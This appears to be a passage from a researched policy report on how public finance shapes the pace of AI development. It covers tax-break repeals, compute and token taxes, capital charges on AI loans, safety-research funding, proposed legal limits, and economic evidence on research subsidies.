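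The failure of a model developer would be more disruptive than that of a neocloud. A developer's main assets are its models, contracts and staff, and researchers can leave for a competitor while the court is still looking for a buyer. The buyer might keep only the products that earn money and cancel long-term research. Any foreign buyer would probably face a national-security review.

A rescue would keep the developer's research team together and preserve its chip orders. This would speed up AI development only slightly if Google or Microsoft would otherwise have hired the same people and rented the same data centres. The effect would be much larger if the whole industry had lost access to credit, because a public promise to lend could then restart construction at many companies, as the Fed's promise to buy bonds reopened the bond market in 2020.

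## Using public finance to slow AI or to pay for safety

While Congress argued over rescuing AI companies, several American states were withdrawing support from the data centres those companies use. Federal lawmakers also proposed new taxes on AI. Most of these measures are meant to protect budgets or workers, and only a few proposals, mainly from researchers, are meant to slow AI development itself.

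### States that withdrew tax breaks

At least 38 states now offer data centres some kind of incentive, such as an exemption from sales tax on servers, according to a KPMG adviser quoted by Leddy, in *States diverge on data center tax incentives*. Hindustan Times' *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks* reports that legislators or governors in more than ten states have now turned against these breaks. The main steps in 2026 include:

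| State | Step | Revenue at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Governor paused new applications in May | Over $1.5 billion in 2025 |
| Virginia | Kept its exemption but approved a tax on data-centre electricity in June | About $1.6 billion a year |
| New Jersey | Cancelled the rest of a tax credit created in 2024 | $250 million |
| Washington | Ended the exemption for replacement servers on 1 July | About $60 million a year |
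| Illinois | Governor paused new agreements from 1 July | No published figure |
| Maine | Excluded data centres that open from 1 August from some tax breaks | No published figure |

Ohio had expected its exemption to cost $136 million, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*. Governor Mike DeWine paused the exemption after a local news outlet reported the real cost. The pause does not affect Amazon, Meta or Google, which signed contracts that protect their exemptions for decades.

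Virginia's Senate wanted to end the state's tax exemption for data centres. The proposal's sponsor, Louise Lucas, said the money should go to struggling families, while unionised electricians warned that construction jobs would leave the state, according to Mountain Media News' *Workers, Speaker Scott criticize plan to axe data center tax exemption*. The legislature ended its regular session without a budget because of the dispute. It then agreed on a tax on data-centre electricity, which Taylor (2026) describes as the first statewide tax of its kind in America in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*.

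Officials elsewhere gave similar reasons. In Washington, a state budget official said data centres had become major users of electricity and created fewer permanent jobs than expected (The Spokesman-Review, *WA data centers lose tax exemptions starting July 1*). Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the state's last exemption for new data centres, which would raise more than $25 million a year. In Pennsylvania, where the House voted in June to revoke the state's exemption, one supporter of the repeal compared the building boom to a speculative "gold rush".

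The danger of advanced AI played almost no part in these decisions. The closest case is the group Washington AI Resistance, which wants Washington state to pause data-centre construction. But Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* that even the group's president spoke of the costs to communities.

Repeal would also be a weak way to slow AI. Epoch AI's $44 billion data centre contains about $30 billion of computing hardware, so a 6% sales tax on the hardware would add $1.8 billion, or 4%, to the up-front cost. A company can avoid the tax by building in Indiana, Wyoming or Kentucky, which expanded its exemption in 2025. A tax adviser quoted by Hindustan Times calls the opposition "a passing fad" and is steering his clients toward other state tax breaks.

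### Taxing compute

A *compute tax* would charge companies for the computing power they use. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, supports one and wants the revenue to go directly to the public, according to PYMNTS. The Nobel-winning economist Simon Johnson has called it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", though he was discussing jobs, not the risk of losing control of AI. Albrecht quotes and rejects Johnson's view in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*.

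The most detailed bill in Congress would tax AI sales instead of compute. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee introduced it in the summer of 2026. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their *tokens*, the small units of data that models process, or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from models.

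At the tax's starting rate, a company with $10 billion of AI revenue would pay at least $300 million. That would cover less than three days of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter 2026 level, so the tax would redistribute some of the industry's income but hardly slow the industry down.

Most proposals designed to slow AI have not been implemented. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, would limit the total compute each company can use for research and development. Companies below that limit would pay a tax that rose with their use. The essay would also cap the compute used in any single training run. Its author is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable. Another theoretical proposal, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), borrows tradable permits from pollution policy, but its aim is to make AI more efficient.

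Which AI work a tax reaches depends on what is taxed. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a tax on tokens sold to customers misses the training of new models. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use made up about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. A tax on rented compute would reach training, but companies could avoid it by building their own data centres, unless it also covered compute they own and use themselves. An electricity tax would cover everything a data centre does, but electricity is only about 7% of a data centre's yearly cost, so a 50% tax would raise that cost by only 3.5%.

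Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that a tax cannot both slow AI much and raise a lot of money, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base. This is too strong as a general rule. Suppose developers spend a fixed $100 billion a year on compute, including tax. A 2% tax raises about $2 billion and leaves them about $98 billion of compute. A 100% tax raises $50 billion and halves their compute. The conflict they describe does arise if companies can easily avoid the tax, or if the rate is so high that they give up.

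The chip shortage could also limit how much a tax on compute slows AI. If chip plants can sell everything they make, a worldwide tax may at first only lower the prices chipmakers receive. The plants would still produce the same number of chips until the tax had taken much of the chipmakers' profit. A tax in one country would instead send more of the chips to buyers elsewhere.

### Attaching safety conditions to subsidies

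A government could refuse a tax break or loan to any AI company that failed an independent safety audit. No member of Congress appears to have sponsored this idea, although several proposals use the same method for other purposes.

*Special Compute Zones*, from the Washington think tank IFP, comes closest. It proposes that the government help computing sites of at least 5 gigawatts with energy and permits, on condition that they protect their systems from Chinese state-backed hackers. IFP suggests adapting the Defense Department's existing security standards. Such standards could stop a foreign government from stealing a dangerous model, but would not show whether the model was safe.

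The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, wants conditions on all federal investment in AI. Its paper *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes barring recipients from also taking local tax abatements and requiring them to obtain all state and local approvals. As a model for enforcement, it cites an existing federal rule that can make a company repay all the aid it received.

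Senator Mark Warner's data-centre bill of July 2026 would deny AI data centres the immediate tax write-off for new equipment unless they earned a high green-building rating, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Congress could require a safety audit instead. But data-centre owners claim the write-off, while their tenants usually train the models, so the law would have to make the owner's tax break depend on the tenant's audit.

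Like the stem-cell rules, such a condition affects only those who want the money. In the earlier example, the write-off was worth about $360 million on $10 billion of chips, which cost $2.77 billion a year to finance. If an audit kept the chips idle for more than seven weeks, the company would save money by giving up the write-off.

### Capital charges on AI loans

Bank regulators could make AI loans more expensive by requiring banks to hold more capital against them. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* notes that it costs a bank more than other funding. Regulators multiply each loan by a *risk weight*, and the bank must hold a set share of the result as capital.

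Suppose the required share is 10%. With a risk weight of 100%, a $100 loan needs $10 of capital. Doubling the weight to 200% raises this to $20, so the bank replaces $10 of debt with $10 of capital. If capital costs 12% a year and debt costs 5%, the change costs the bank 70 cents a year:

$10 × (12% − 5%) = $0.70

If the bank passes on the full cost, the interest rate on the loan rises by 0.7 percentage points. The actual increase may be smaller, because more capital makes the bank safer, so its investors may accept a lower return.

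| Risk weight | Capital per $100 lent | Change in the loan's interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | $6.50 | About 0.25 points lower |
| 95% | $9.50 | About 0.04 points lower |
| 100% | $10 | – |
| 200% | $20 | 0.7 points higher |
| 1,000% | $100 | 6.3 points higher |

Raising the interest rate from 12% to 12.7% would increase the yearly payment on $10 billion of chips by less than 2%, and on a building financed over 20 years by about 4%. At a risk weight of 1,000%, the bank's shareholders would have to fund the whole loan. Even that would raise the rate by less than private investors did in the autumn of 2026, when the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds rose by about eight points.

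Regulators could also, in theory, raise capital charges on AI loans, but the idea has no prominent sponsor. American regulators moved the other way in March 2026, when they proposed lowering the standard risk weight for company loans from 100% to 95%, according to Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026). Under a separate method for the largest banks, the weight could fall by up to 35 percentage points, as Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains.

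Critics of the AI debt boom have mostly asked for disclosure and for limits on other investors. In June 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make banks, insurers and funds report their AI exposure, according to the Alternative Credit Council's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* suggests that the federal government could make pension funds sell securities that depend on data centres.

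The main weakness of a capital charge is that it applies only to banks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued that overly strict requirements push lending to less regulated firms (reported in Getlen, 2026, *The Newly Proposed Rules on Banks' Capital Requirements*). Recent AI deals show how this could happen. Some large banks left Anthropic's $63 billion chip financing because they feared too much exposure to one company, according to a Financial Times report relayed by World Journal. The organisers still expected to sell the debt to a wider group of institutional investors. ING and Société Générale were also trying to sell up to $800 million of data-centre loans.

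A regulator would have to base the charge on the risk of loss, as with the ECB's climate factor. The US bank regulator OCC gave some grounds for such a charge on 13 November, when it warned banks about opaque financing and hardware that quickly loses value (Hill, 2026, *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom*).

### Public money for safety research

Governments can also pay for research into making AI safer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants for work on keeping AI systems under human control and acting as people intend. The project began in July 2025 with about £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. Some of this money comes from companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

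ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, announced £59 million over several years for its Safeguarded AI programme. It originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's proposed actions against a mathematical description of the world and a list of safety requirements. The system could act only if the gatekeeper could show that the risk was acceptably low. This would give stronger assurance than testing alone, but only if the description of the world was accurate.

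The closest American equivalent to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models and develops standards. It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give it $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The National Science Foundation has also paid for safety research, including a $20 million programme announced in 2023 with the charity Open Philanthropy.

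| Funding | Amount | How long it would pay for Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year | About 2 hours |
| Alignment Project | £27 million in total | About 8 hours |
| AISI | Just under $60 million a year | About 13 hours |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million over several years | About 17 hours |
| US pledge for AI in science, July 2026 | $5 billion | About 46 days |

The AISI figure is based on Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The American science pledge, reported by Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, supports scientists' use of AI, so only part of it is likely to improve AI itself. The British government has promised up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer, almost nine times the combined funding for the Alignment Project and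 Safeguarded AI.

These comparisons exaggerate the imbalance because much safety research needs skilled people more than huge computers. They also omit AI companies' own spending on safety. Still, $10 million a year would pay for only about 40 specialists at $250,000 each, and CAISI has to compete with AI companies to hire them.

More money would not solve all of CAISI's problems. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days in April 2026, and that the administration stopped the center from publishing model assessments in June. AI companies also have no legal duty to follow CAISI's advice.

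A tax could provide steadier funding. Faivre and Cen compare such a tax to the fees that tobacco companies pay toward their own federal regulation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending on compute at an annual rate of about $40 billion, so a 0.25% levy on that spending would raise the $100 million that Obernolte has in mind. A levy this small would not slow developers down.

Another proposal would subsidise safety work inside companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) suggests a 25% tax credit for AI security research if a company spends more on it than in the previous year. This requirement limits payments for work that would have happened anyway, but a company could still relabel ordinary engineering as security research.

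### Finance as a brake

One argument for slowing AI through finance is that few organisations build the largest data centres. Five companies spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. Loans to these companies or their partners are hard to hide. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* describes a single $38 billion loan package for Oracle sites in Texas and Wisconsin. Lenders examine such projects closely, and the Bank of England has begun asking banks for details of their data-centre loans.

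A tax or capital charge can also change in small steps as evidence arrives. The House bill would do this automatically by linking its tax rates to unemployment. A safety measure could instead raise the rate when tests found a dangerous ability, although legislators would have to trust whoever ran the tests.

Companies with enough cash, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, can avoid any measure that works through lending. But West (2026) told a Senate committee that even the richest companies now rely partly on debt, so a restriction on credit would affect their expansion, though probably not their existing research. Companies could not avoid a compute tax by paying cash for their chips.

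The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. ITIF, a think tank that favours faster innovation, warns in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that a compute tax would drive investment abroad and weaken American leadership. The Effective Altruism Forum essay replies that an international agreement may become possible, or that the United States may gain a large enough lead to slow down alone. Neither condition exists yet. A government that acts before then would have to accept that some of the work would move abroad or rivals would catch up.

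ITIF also expects higher costs to hurt smaller firms most. Capital charges would have the same effect, because a start-up without a strong credit rating has fewer other ways to borrow. A government could exempt companies below a certain size or charge a higher rate on larger amounts of compute. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may then split up or restructure to stay below the threshold. But a firm training a frontier model needs so much compute in one place that it would struggle to do this, provided officials counted companies under common control as one.

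A tax may also charge the wrong companies. In a discussion of *Data Taxation*, a proposal to slow AI by taxing training data, one commenter notes that the first developer to reach a new level of ability creates most of the added risk, while later developers of similar models add less. A flat tax would charge both the same for the same amount of data. A flat rate suits a carbon tax better because each tonne of emissions does roughly equal harm. A rate that rises with the amount of data used would help, but a developer with a more efficient method could still reach a dangerous level first and pay little.

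### A direct legal limit

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced a bill that would instead permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency set safety rules. Companies that broke the law could face forced dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison, according to MeriTalk.

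The Frontier Act, a narrower bill with sponsors from both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains. In July 2026 New York's governor imposed a one-year halt on new data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, although her reasons were utility bills and natural resources.

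The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with fixed limits in 1974. A government that sets a tax knows the price but has to guess how much of the activity will continue. If it sets a limit, it knows the amount but has to guess what compliance will cost. A limit is the safer choice when a little too much of the activity could do enormous damage. The Effective Altruism Forum essay similarly proposes a fixed cap for sudden dangers, such as a model that escapes human control, and a tax for harms that grow gradually as AI improves.

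A legal limit also binds companies that could easily afford a tax. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that a company may treat a tax as the price of carrying on, which is a serious flaw if the harm is irreversible. But a limit shares some of the problems of financial measures. Research can move abroad, and officials must define the forbidden work in a way that companies cannot easily get around. If officials define it by compute, they need the same records as they would for a compute tax.

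In the United States, a tax is easier to pass than most other laws. The Senate can approve tax measures by a simple majority through *budget reconciliation*, while opponents can block most other bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. This would help Democrats when they take control of Congress in January 2027. President Trump could still veto either kind of law, and he has repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI.

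## Whether public money changes the pace of research

Governments have used all these instruments to encourage or discourage some activity, but researchers have rarely measured what happened to the research itself. The table compares the nine cases. Several of its figures for the public share are rough estimates.

| Case | Instrument | Direction | Public share of the money | Can others replace it? | Measured effect |
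|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, 1973–1993 | Grants | Down, up, down | Most of it in the 1970s, less by the late 1980s | Rarely in the 1970s | No count of lost research |
| Stem cells and viruses | Conditions on grants | Down | About half for stem cells; probably most for risky virus work | Yes, at rich universities | Stem-cell output up to 59% below expected, then a recovery; no estimate for viruses |
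| Credit for greener firms | Bond purchases, collateral rules, cheap loans | Up | Small | Easily | Yields on eligible green bonds 0.51 points lower; effect on emissions unclear |
| China | State funds, directed loans, vouchers | Up | Large in chips; about 19% of DeepSeek's two rounds | Easily for DeepSeek, less so for chipmakers | Mixed for older subsidies; none for the AI fund |
| EU and Britain | Computing time, public supercomputers | Up | At most 23% of a typical gigafactory | Not for most universities | None yet |
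| American infrastructure | Tax relief, loans | Up | Write-off worth 3.6% of a chip's price | Usually | Cheaper loans for utilities; extra capacity unknown |
| Public shareholdings | Share purchases | Up | No known federal stake in a frontier developer | Easily, while investors are eager | None for research |
| A possible rescue | Emergency loans, guarantees | Up | None so far | Not if all lenders withdraw | None for AI |
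| Slowing AI | Taxes, repealed tax breaks, capital charges | Down | Sales-tax breaks worth about 4% of a data centre | Easily, by moving or borrowing elsewhere | None yet |

If a government withdraws all its money from a field, total funding falls by the public share multiplied by the fraction of it that other funders do not replace. If public money covers half of the field's funding and other funders replace 40% of that, the total falls by 30%. If it covers only 4% and others replace half, the total falls by 2%. This arithmetic does not apply to rescues, because a promise of support can restart private lending before the state has paid anything.

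These cases don't show how much each factor matters. Governments usually pay for most of a field because private investors do not want to, so a large public share and a lack of other funders tend to occur together. Only the stem-cell case has an estimate of lost research based on a comparison with another field, and nobody has measured how any of the recent programmes affected frontier models. Economists have better evidence on research subsidies in other industries.

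### Grants and tax relief for small firms

Officials tend to subsidise promising firms, which would probably have done well anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the subsidy helped. Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, avoided this problem in studying the US Energy Department's grants to small businesses. Officials rank the applicants in each competition before they know how many will win. On average 11 firms apply and one or two succeed, so the lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser should be similar. Comparing firms on either side of such a cutoff is called a *regression discontinuity*.

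Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, estimated that a first grant from the U.S. Department of Energy, worth up to $150,000 by 2013, raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%. In the published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), the effects are stronger for firms that had more trouble raising money. Her later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), adds that winners later had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had without the grant.

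The grants' effect on patents is positive, but its size is uncertain. Howell weighted each patent by how often later inventors cited it. The increase is about 250% in the 2019 report, while the National Academies cite her 2017 article for an increase of at least 30%. She could not link individual patents to the work the grants paid for.

Larger grants achieved less per dollar. A second-phase award of up to $1 million doubled a firm's citation-weighted patents but had no detectable effect on jobs or revenue. Howell explains in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that nearly 40% of first-phase winners never applied for a second-phase award, and that many of them had already found venture capital. Firms that had won many grants also gained little, apparently because the awards replaced private money.

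Britain provides similar evidence on tax relief. Small and medium-sized firms there could deduct more than the full cost of their research from taxable profits, and those without profits could take a cash payment. In 2008 the government doubled the scheme's size limits, raising the ceiling on a firm's assets from €43 million to €86 million. *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) compared firms whose 2007 assets were just below the new ceiling with firms just above it. Research spending more than doubled at the firms below the ceiling, and their patents rose by about 60%. The paper calculates that between 2006 and 2011 the whole scheme produced about $2 of private research for every $1 it cost taxpayers.

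Firms can inflate such results by relabelling ordinary spending as research. A study of China cited by Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors found that relabelling made up about 30% of the apparent increase. Relabelling is a less likely explanation in Britain, where patents also rose. In the version of their paper published in 2023, Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors attribute the large effects to firms that were short of finance, which matches Howell's result.

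Part of the benefit goes to firms that receive no subsidy. The British study found more innovation at companies working on related technologies. *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that for each patent produced by a recipient of an American energy grant, other inventors produce three.

### Defence budgets and engineers' pay

Results for small firms may not hold when a government increases spending across a whole industry. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examined this with data on industries in OECD countries and on French companies. It used predicted changes in defence research budgets, because these budgets change for military and political reasons that have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects. Public funding increased private spending instead of displacing it, with a 10% rise in publicly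 funded research leading to roughly 5% more privately funded research in the same industry or firm.

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) is less encouraging. Most research spending pays salaries, and a country cannot train many more physicists within a year or two, so when the American government spent more, it largely bid up the pay of existing scientists. Goolsbee used data from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Aeronautical and electrical engineers gained, while civil and mining engineers, who did little defence work, did not.

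Measuring research by spending counts those pay rises as extra research. Goolsbee calculated that this may make the usual estimates of subsidies' effects 30–50% too high. Companies without public contracts also had to pay the higher salaries, so they could afford less research of their own.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Moretti and his co-authors found that research employment rose along with spending, so higher pay cannot explain all of their result. Shortages of skilled people also ease over time as students choose better-paid subjects and companies recruit abroad, so a subsidy may mostly raise pay in its first years and add more research later.

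### A field short of chips, power and specialists

Howell's and Dechezleprêtre's findings probably apply to AI start-ups and university groups that cannot afford enough compute, but they provide little evidence about the largest developers. A $150,000 grant would cover about two minutes of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

Goolsbee's mechanism applies best to frontier AI, where it now affects scarce chips and grid connections as well as people. Specialist pay is a smaller part of developers' costs, but higher pay can still do harm. *Defensive Hiring* argues that large companies sometimes recruit researchers partly to raise wages for potential competitors, and that this works best when researchers are scarce. Public support for the largest developers could therefore make it harder for start-ups and universities to hire researchers.

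Some subsidies are meant for businesses that use AI models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a developer can respond by raising its fees or making its model harder to adapt, and so take back part of the benefit. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a subsidy that pays part of a developer's compute bill. Consumers gain, but their gain can exceed the public cost only when a combined measure of the industry's costs is low enough. Compute subsidies may therefore be hardest to justify when costs are high, which is when companies are most likely to ask for them.

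Investors in AI may also care little about a modest tax break. Many American states give tax credits to *angel investors*, people who put their own money into young companies. Howell and four colleagues found that the credits increased these investments by about 18% but did not appear to create jobs or more high-tech companies. Professional investors in start-ups expect most of their profit to come from a few enormous successes. One told the researchers, "I’m more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." People who expect AI to be worth trillions of dollars probably think the same way.

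### What $10 billion of support adds

Suppose a government gives AI companies $10 billion for computing. They use $7 billion of it for work they had already planned, and keep the money they would otherwise have spent. The other $3 billion pays for extra work, but the added demand for scarce chips raises prices by 10%:

extra work = ($10 billion − $7 billion) ÷ 1.10 = about $2.7 billion

Each public dollar therefore buys 27 cents' worth of extra research, measured at the old prices. If chip plants had spare capacity and prices did not change, it would buy 30 cents' worth.

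The 27-cent figure is too high because the planned work also becomes more expensive. If the companies still spend only $7 billion on it, they get about $0.6 billion less computing than they expected, which reduces the net gain to $2.1 billion. Buyers without public support face the same higher prices. If they were spending $23 billion and cannot spend more, they lose $2.1 billion of computing. The world total then does not change, and buyers spend $33 billion instead of $30 billion on the same chips.

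Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to convert extra computing into time. They measure progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. Training compute improves models directly, and compute for experiments helps researchers find better methods. If both kinds keep growing together, then

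growth of time horizon = c × growth of research compute

where c is a constant that Whitfill and his co-authors estimate from past data. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. They checked part of this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which each family's members use the same methods but different amounts of compute. The results fitted fairly well, though they call the evidence limited.

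If Anthropic alone received the extra $2.7 billion of computing over a year, that would add nearly 7% to the $40 billion a year it was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending grows about fourfold a year, so it would reach the same level about 17 days later without the public money. On this model, $10 billion of public money would bring the company's progress forward by two to three weeks.

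The calculation assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits progress. It also assumes that AI systems could not improve AI software quickly without more chips. If they could, a small early advantage could matter much more.

### Staying ahead and provoking rivals

Supporters often argue that subsidies help a country stay ahead of its rivals. A subsidy can do this even if it only moves chips from one country to another. But American subsidies are less able to take chips from China, because export controls already keep the best Nvidia chips out. Many of the extra chips would instead come from buyers in allied countries or from other American firms.

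A lead may also be brief. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, treats superior models and computing power as central to the contest between the leading powers, but notes that open models have consistently come close to the frontier within months. Supporters of subsidies can answer that a few months are enough to find and fix weaknesses in important software before an opponent can exploit them. This argument is strongest when the government uses the time for this work, but a general tax credit does not require anyone to do it.

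Critics suspect that the race mainly serves companies that want public money. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes investment, subsidies and export controls that help dominant AI firms in the name of the national interest. Data & Society (2026), another research group critical of the industry, warns of a "Big AI State" that uses public power to sustain AI investment. Their suspicion is reasonable, but an argument can be true even if companies profit from it. A more useful question is whether a particular subsidy removes a shortage that private money cannot.

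Another objection is that subsidies provoke rivals to spend too. Japan's Fifth Generation project helped British and American officials win money for AI in the 1980s. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* describes how, in 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly discussing stakes in American AI companies while China's national AI fund was negotiating to invest in DeepSeek.

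Similar timing does not prove that one government was copying the other. China started its chip fund in 2014, long before the American talks, and The Wire China describes stark differences between the two strategies. Moretti and his co-authors found that government-funded research in one country also raised private research in the same industry abroad. Either competition or the spread of useful discoveries across borders could explain this.

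When governments match each other's subsidies, the money is most wasted if supply is fixed. If two governments each give their companies $10 billion to buy chips from plants that are already at full capacity, neither side gains on the other, and most of the $20 billion goes to the chipmakers. If each government pays for new power lines instead, both countries get more usable capacity, and AI development may speed up overall.

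### Risks that investors do not pay for

An investor in an AI company can lose no more than the investment, but an accident with a powerful model could cause other people far greater losses. Private investors may therefore put too much money into dangerous work, and a subsidy would add to the excess. The problem grows if the state also protects investors from losses. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *Did Sam Altman Accidentally Admit That the AI Bubble Is Here?* that the American government is "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what".

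The best reply is that investors also ignore benefits to others. Studies cited by Dechezleprêtre et al. put society's return on research at 30–50% a year, compared with 7–15% for the firm that pays for it. This gap is the usual economic case for subsidising research. But those figures are averages for ordinary industries, and they would not include a rare disaster larger than any in the past.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how cheaper compute affects safety. In their model, competing developers divide their compute between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. In one example, both improve with the square root of the compute devoted to them. But a more capable system is harder to make safe.

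Suppose a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 9 to 1, and it doubles its compute for both performance and safety. If each 1% gain in performance makes safety 0.5% worse, the odds improve to 10.7 to 1. If each 1% gain makes safety 1.5% worse, they fall to 7.6 to 1. The break-even point in this example is 1%, above which a tax on compute makes identical developers safer and a subsidy makes them less safe. Below it, the reverse is true.

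Jensen and his co-authors also found that a very large subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster extremely unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and the developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may only intensify the race, even if the recipient is somewhat more cautious than its rivals. A government would need to know how quickly AI becomes harder to control as it improves, and nobody has measured this reliably. The model also leaves out new competitors, which a state-supported monopoly might attract.

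### After a funding slump

Some people doubt that a loss of funding would slow AI for long. They argue that ideas and better chips would accumulate during the slump, and that developers would catch up quickly once investors returned. A sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady progress because governments and safety researchers would have less time to react.

In the model by Whitfill and his co-authors, a developer's compute would have to grow unusually fast after a slump for the developer to recover fully. If compute normally grows fourfold a year, it is 16 times as large after two years. Suppose a slump means it only doubles in the first year. It must then grow eightfold in the second year to return to the original path. If it grows fourfold a year from then on, the developer stays six months behind.

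Whitfill and his co-authors applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. They projected that AI models able to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Their starting trend had the time horizon doubling every seven months. Both dates are probably too late, because METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, reported in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The forecast still illustrates why slower growth in compute could have a lasting effect.

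A burst of eightfold growth is most likely when there is a stock of unused chips. A legal pause on large training runs could create such a stock if companies kept building data centres during the pause. In a funding slump, chipmakers lose orders and cancel new plants, so fewer chips are available for a later burst. Chips sold by bankrupt owners would add little, because most would already have been running models.

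The history of neural networks offers some support for the catch-up argument. After years of little interest, the field progressed very quickly once computers became powerful enough in the 2010s. But researchers trained these systems on graphics chips that the video-game industry had paid to develop. AI companies now fund much of the development of advanced chips, so a slump in AI would probably slow hardware development too.

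Researchers may also share less if they have to find new funders. Howell and four colleagues followed employees on research grants at 22 American universities when federal funding in their fields fell. NBER reports that the affected researchers were twice as likely to become inventors on a patent but only about half as likely to found a high-tech company. They published less, especially basic research and frequently cited work. Private funders had replaced part of the federal money and kept more of the results, so anyone trying to catch up would have less published work to build on.
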